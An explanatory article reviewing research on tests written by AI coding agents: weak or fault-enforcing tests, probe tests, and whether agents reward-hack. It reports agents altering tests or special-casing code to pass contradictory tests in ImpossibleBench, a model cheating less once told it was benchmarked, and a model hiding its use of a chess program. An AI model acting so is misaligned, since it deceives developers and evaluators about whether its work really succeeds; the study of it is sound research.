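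Hora and Robbes found that agents added mocks more often than people did in 2025 commits (36% against 26%), but the gap is smaller when both work in the same repository. In 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median shares were 27% for agents and 24% for people, a negligible difference. In 179 repositories with more agent activity, they were 36% and 28%, which the researchers class as a small effect. Agents do seem to add mocks more often, but some of the original gap reflects which projects use agents.

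### Why the counts disagree

The published percentages differ mainly because they are shares of different things.

| Source | What the percentage is a share of | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banik and colleagues | Patches to test files that add no strong check | 80.2% | not measured |
| Jhanglani and colleagues | Recognised assertions that are weak | 14.6% | 11.9% |
| Pasternak and colleagues | Tests that pass with the code emptied | 8.1% to 13.5% | 10.7% |
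| Pasternak and colleagues | Codex runs that kept a faulty oracle | 11.1% | not measured |
| Milanese and colleagues | New tests with no explicit oracle | 6.4% | 10.6% |
| Leith | Tests with a critical flaw (Extractor) | 2.0% | 0.3% to 1.5% |

Suppose an agent makes ten patches to test files. Seven rename variables, one adds a single check that something exists, and two each add ten exact comparisons. Eight of the ten patches (80%) add no strong check, but only one of the 21 new assertions (5%) is weak. Both figures are correct, but the first makes the tests look worse than they are. The second can make them look better than they are because it leaves out tests with no assertions.

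Scores for single tests also can't be compared with scores for suites. Leith measured whether the tests Claude wrote do their job, so missing tests don't lower the score. TestSuiteBench measured how many broken requirements a whole suite catches, and a suite made up entirely of sound tests can still miss half of them.

Even among whole suites, the score depends heavily on the choice of mutants. TestSuiteBench and the study by Pasternak and colleagues both tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the age of the models can't explain the difference in their scores. Opus 5's suites killed 81.8% of the mutants in the Pasternak study's 240 projects but 55.5% in TestSuiteBench. Sol's suites killed 72.4% and 37.7%, respectively.

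The mutants in the 240 projects were generic changes, such as a plus sign swapped for a minus. Such a change often alters many results at once, so almost any test that runs the line and checks a result will fail. TestSuiteBench's mutants are much narrower. Access to the source code may also have helped the agents in the 240 projects, although Sol's score on TestSuiteBench hardly rose when it was allowed to run the finished program.

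The human suites scored 62.5% on the generic mutants, and nobody knows how much lower they would score on the narrow ones. Their score might drop less than the agents' did, because many of the Django and Pandas tests were written after a user reported a particular bug, and such tests may catch narrow faults that generic mutants don't represent.

The age of the models explains some of the remaining disagreement. The patches that Banik and colleagues rated are more than a year old. In Quay, Leith found critical flaws in 24 of 233 tests (10.3%) written by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models, compared with 3.7% for Opus 4.6 and later. Both groups come from one project and went through the same review, so the newer models probably write better tests, although the maintainers' instructions may also have improved.

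None of this evidence addresses Houston's original complaint about tautological tests. The favourable comparisons mostly measure whether a test checks something, and much less whether it expects the right answer, so most of the measures count tautological tests as sound.

A decisive experiment would give people and current agents the same written specifications and programs that violate them in known places. Both groups would write test suites within the same budget, and nobody would edit the suites. Researchers would then count the tests that assert the faulty behaviour, the tests that still pass when the code is emptied, and the narrow faults that each suite misses. TestSuiteBench already supplies the specifications and the narrow faults, but it would still need suites written by people and faulty programs for the testers to work from.

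## Why agents write such tests, and whether it is reward hacking

An agent might write a bad test because it copies the expected result from the code, because it is only trying to see what the code does, or because it writes whatever will pass. These causes can overlap but call for different remedies. A clear specification would help an agent that copies from the code because it has no better source for the expected result, but would do little for one that writes whatever will pass.

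### Copying the answer from the code

Copying is the obvious explanation for tautological tests, and Charoosaei and colleagues argue that the usual way of generating tests encourages it. When a developer's new test fails, the developer checks whether the code or the test is wrong. Tools that generate tests with a language model usually treat the code as correct. They keep a test only if it passes, and they discard a failing test or have the model revise it.

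Suppose a developer runs such a tool on the faulty shipping function, which charges 5 for an order of 50. If the model correctly writes that the charge should be 0, the test fails. The tool will keep the test if the model then changes the 0 to a 5, and discard it otherwise. Either way, no test that reveals the fault gets into the suite, even if the model applied the rule correctly at first.

In October 2026, Charoosaei and colleagues published an experiment on how often this happens:

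1. They took 145 merged pull requests from three large Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and made 60,780 faulty versions through small changes to the code around each pull request.
2. They kept the faulty versions that the project's own tests missed but that a model could write a test to detect.
3. For each of these, Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, but never the correct version. It wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to make it pass.
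4. They ran the test on both the faulty and the correct code.

An ordinary tool would have discarded any test that still failed after six turns. The researchers kept these tests to see what would have been lost.

| On the faulty code | On the correct code | Effect of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| fails | passes | reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
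| passes | passes | misses the fault | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| fails | fails | wrong either way | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. In practice, an ordinary tool would have discarded every fault-revealing test. Of the tests it would have kept, 11% to 29% enforced the fault.

Many of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error. In one SciPy pull request, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The generated test required that error, even though a function that fails on its default settings is plainly broken.

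These rates are for code known to contain a fault, so they don't mean that 8% to 17% of all generated tests are fault-enforcing. The faults were artificial, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. A stronger model might recognise more of the faults, but the researchers suspect that it might also be better at following the tool's instruction to produce a passing test. The experiment can't separate the effect of the rule from the model's own tendency to trust the code, because every test went through the same revision process.

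To see how long fault-enforcing tests last, the researchers put each fault back into the code after each of up to 49 later pull requests. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed with the fault and failed without it. Nearly all the others dropped out because somebody had rewritten the faulty code. This isn't very surprising, since nobody was looking for the faults, but it shows that ordinary development doesn't remove such tests. The projects' own tests eventually caught 36% of the faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

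Copying can't be the whole explanation, though. The agents in TestSuiteBench had no code to copy from, and their suites still missed 45% to 81% of the broken programs. The palindromes in Luu's experiment had correct expected values but could not have revealed the bug. Even in the experiment with Haiku, the largest group of tests passed on both versions of the code, so any weakness in them didn't come from a copied fault. Charoosaei and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, in which generating tests from faulty code greatly reduced fault detection, from an already low 25% to about 14%.

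### Tests written to see what happens

Programmers often run code just to see the result, and so do agents. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined how six models from late 2025 tested their work on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The benchmark uses its own tests to decide whether an agent has solved an issue, so the agent's tests don't count towards the score.

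GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file. In the other five models' files, print statements outnumbered assertions by five to one (44,196 to 8,796). Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 prints and 5 assertions per issue. Most of the prints displayed a function's result, an intermediate value or part of an object, which the agent could read before deciding what to do next. But if such a file stays in the project, nobody will read the output, and a test that prints without asserting anything can fail only by crashing.

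Writing more tests didn't obviously help the agents. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8% of them, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Those two models may simply differ in ability, so Chen and colleagues also changed the prompts and compared each model with itself:

| Model | New instruction | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Change in text read by the model |
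|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write a test file | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write a test file | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no test files | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no test files | 300 | 291 | −33% |

None of the changes in issues solved is statistically significant, but the tests may still be useful. The researchers tried each prompt only once per issue, and Kimi's true loss could be as large as 6.4 percentage points. Agents told to write no test files could still run the project's existing tests or check something with a quick command.

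The result does suggest why agents might take little care over their tests. If a developer trains an agent on tasks scored like this, writing better tests will barely raise its score. However, most of the tests that reach a project aren't leftover probes, since only 6.4% of the new agent tests that Milanese and colleagues found in merged pull requests had no oracle. Agents or reviewers must be removing most of the probes or turning them into proper tests. A leftover probe also wouldn't explain a wrong expected value.

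### Working for the pass

The more worrying possibility is that agents write tests that pass because training has rewarded passing. Reward hacking is when a model scores well on a measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to reward. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that training could, in principle, reward models for seeking apparent success, and that they could then seek it in real work too. A passing test suite is a good example of apparent success, because anyone can see that it passes but few people will check what it tests.

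The best-known experiment on this, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), concerns tests that agents were given rather than tests they wrote. It took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems, and altered the tests to contradict the written description. In one task, the correct count was 2 but the altered test expected 3. Other tasks kept the original assertion and added one that contradicted it. Agents were instructed to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so they could pass only by cheating.

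GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory assertions. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the contradictory tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. The Claude models mostly changed the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including code that treated the tested case specially. Cheating was much rarer on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one altered value.

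On the short problems with contradictory assertions, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when told to implement the description, whether or not the prompt also asked them to pass all the tests. Telling them to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description cut the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. Strict instructions helped less on the SWE-bench tasks, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

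Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting access to the tests. Hiding them reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and worked well for Opus 4.1, though it couldn't stop a model from writing code to suit a particular test. They also let the agent stop and ask for a person's help, which lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but did much less for Opus 4.1.

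Those models are now more than a year old. Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude Mythos Preview and reported it in the model's system card, the document that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the April 2026 card, gives these rates for impossible coding problems:

| Model | No warning | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
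| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

The tasks differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so these rates don't show how much models improved between 2025 and 2026, but newer models do seem to cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside test of Claude Fable 5.2 on honeypots, which are tasks with a deliberately tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model.

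But Fable 5.2 may partly be responding to being tested. In one honeypot, it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice describes these results as very tentative, and the large drop comes from a single task. Still, the added line didn't mention the shortcut or say what behaviour was wanted, so Fable 5.2 apparently could already tell that the shortcut was unwelcome.

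*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a similar finding from Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. The audit found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed. Until Anthropic explains this, a low rate of cheating during evaluation is weak evidence of a low rate in ordinary work.

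### When a weak test is reward hacking

An agent that changes a test it was told to leave alone, so that its own code will pass, is reward hacking, because the test was there to check its work and it passed without doing the work. Outside a benchmark, changing an old test is often right. If the shop starts charging 6 for small orders, someone has to update the tests that expect 5. This is one reason it is hard to tell from merged pull requests whether agents weaken the tests they modify.

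A weak test that an agent writes itself isn't always reward hacking. If the code is correct, a sound test would also have passed, so the agent gained nothing from the weakness except perhaps some saved effort. If the code is wrong, the weak test hides a failure, but the agent may not have known that. An agent that tests a shipping function at 80 and never thinks of trying 50 has made an ordinary mistake, but it would be reward hacking if the agent chose 80 because that test would pass.

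A test that an agent loosened after a failure is more suspicious, but the change could be innocent if the agent had misread the requirement and corrected the test after looking it up. The record of the agent's work would show the change, and it should also show whether the agent consulted the requirement or just tried assertions until one passed.

Sometimes the agent's written reasoning reveals the motive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning in which a model considers how it will be graded or rewarded. The closest example in the studies of test writing is the Codex run in which the agent's test required the wrong area for a circle even though the agent had recognised the mistake. But the agent had been told to make the whole suite pass without changing the program, so it may have been following instructions badly rather than pursuing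 a reward. Some of the 11.1% of runs in which Codex kept a faulty oracle may not have involved a deliberate choice either. However, a model can act on a motive without writing it down, so the absence of such reasoning doesn't rule out reward hacking.

Researchers could get better evidence by changing the reward and seeing whether the tests change. They could give agents the same task and instructions, but reward some during training for passing tests and others for catching planted faults. If the agents rewarded for passing wrote more vacuous tests and loosened more assertions, that reward would be a cause. If both groups wrote equally weak tests, lack of skill or care would be a better explanation. The studies that counted weak tests didn't vary the reward, so their rates don't show which explanation is right.

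Changing the instructions is easier, but the results are harder to interpret. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra was supposed to show its own ability at chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that told the model to rely on its own thinking, and it used the program in none of 5 games. Astra may have originally interpreted its ability as including its tools, or the definition may have worked as a ban on the program. The large effect of instructions in ImpossibleBench is open to the same doubt, but less so, because even the loosest prompt told models not to modify the tests.
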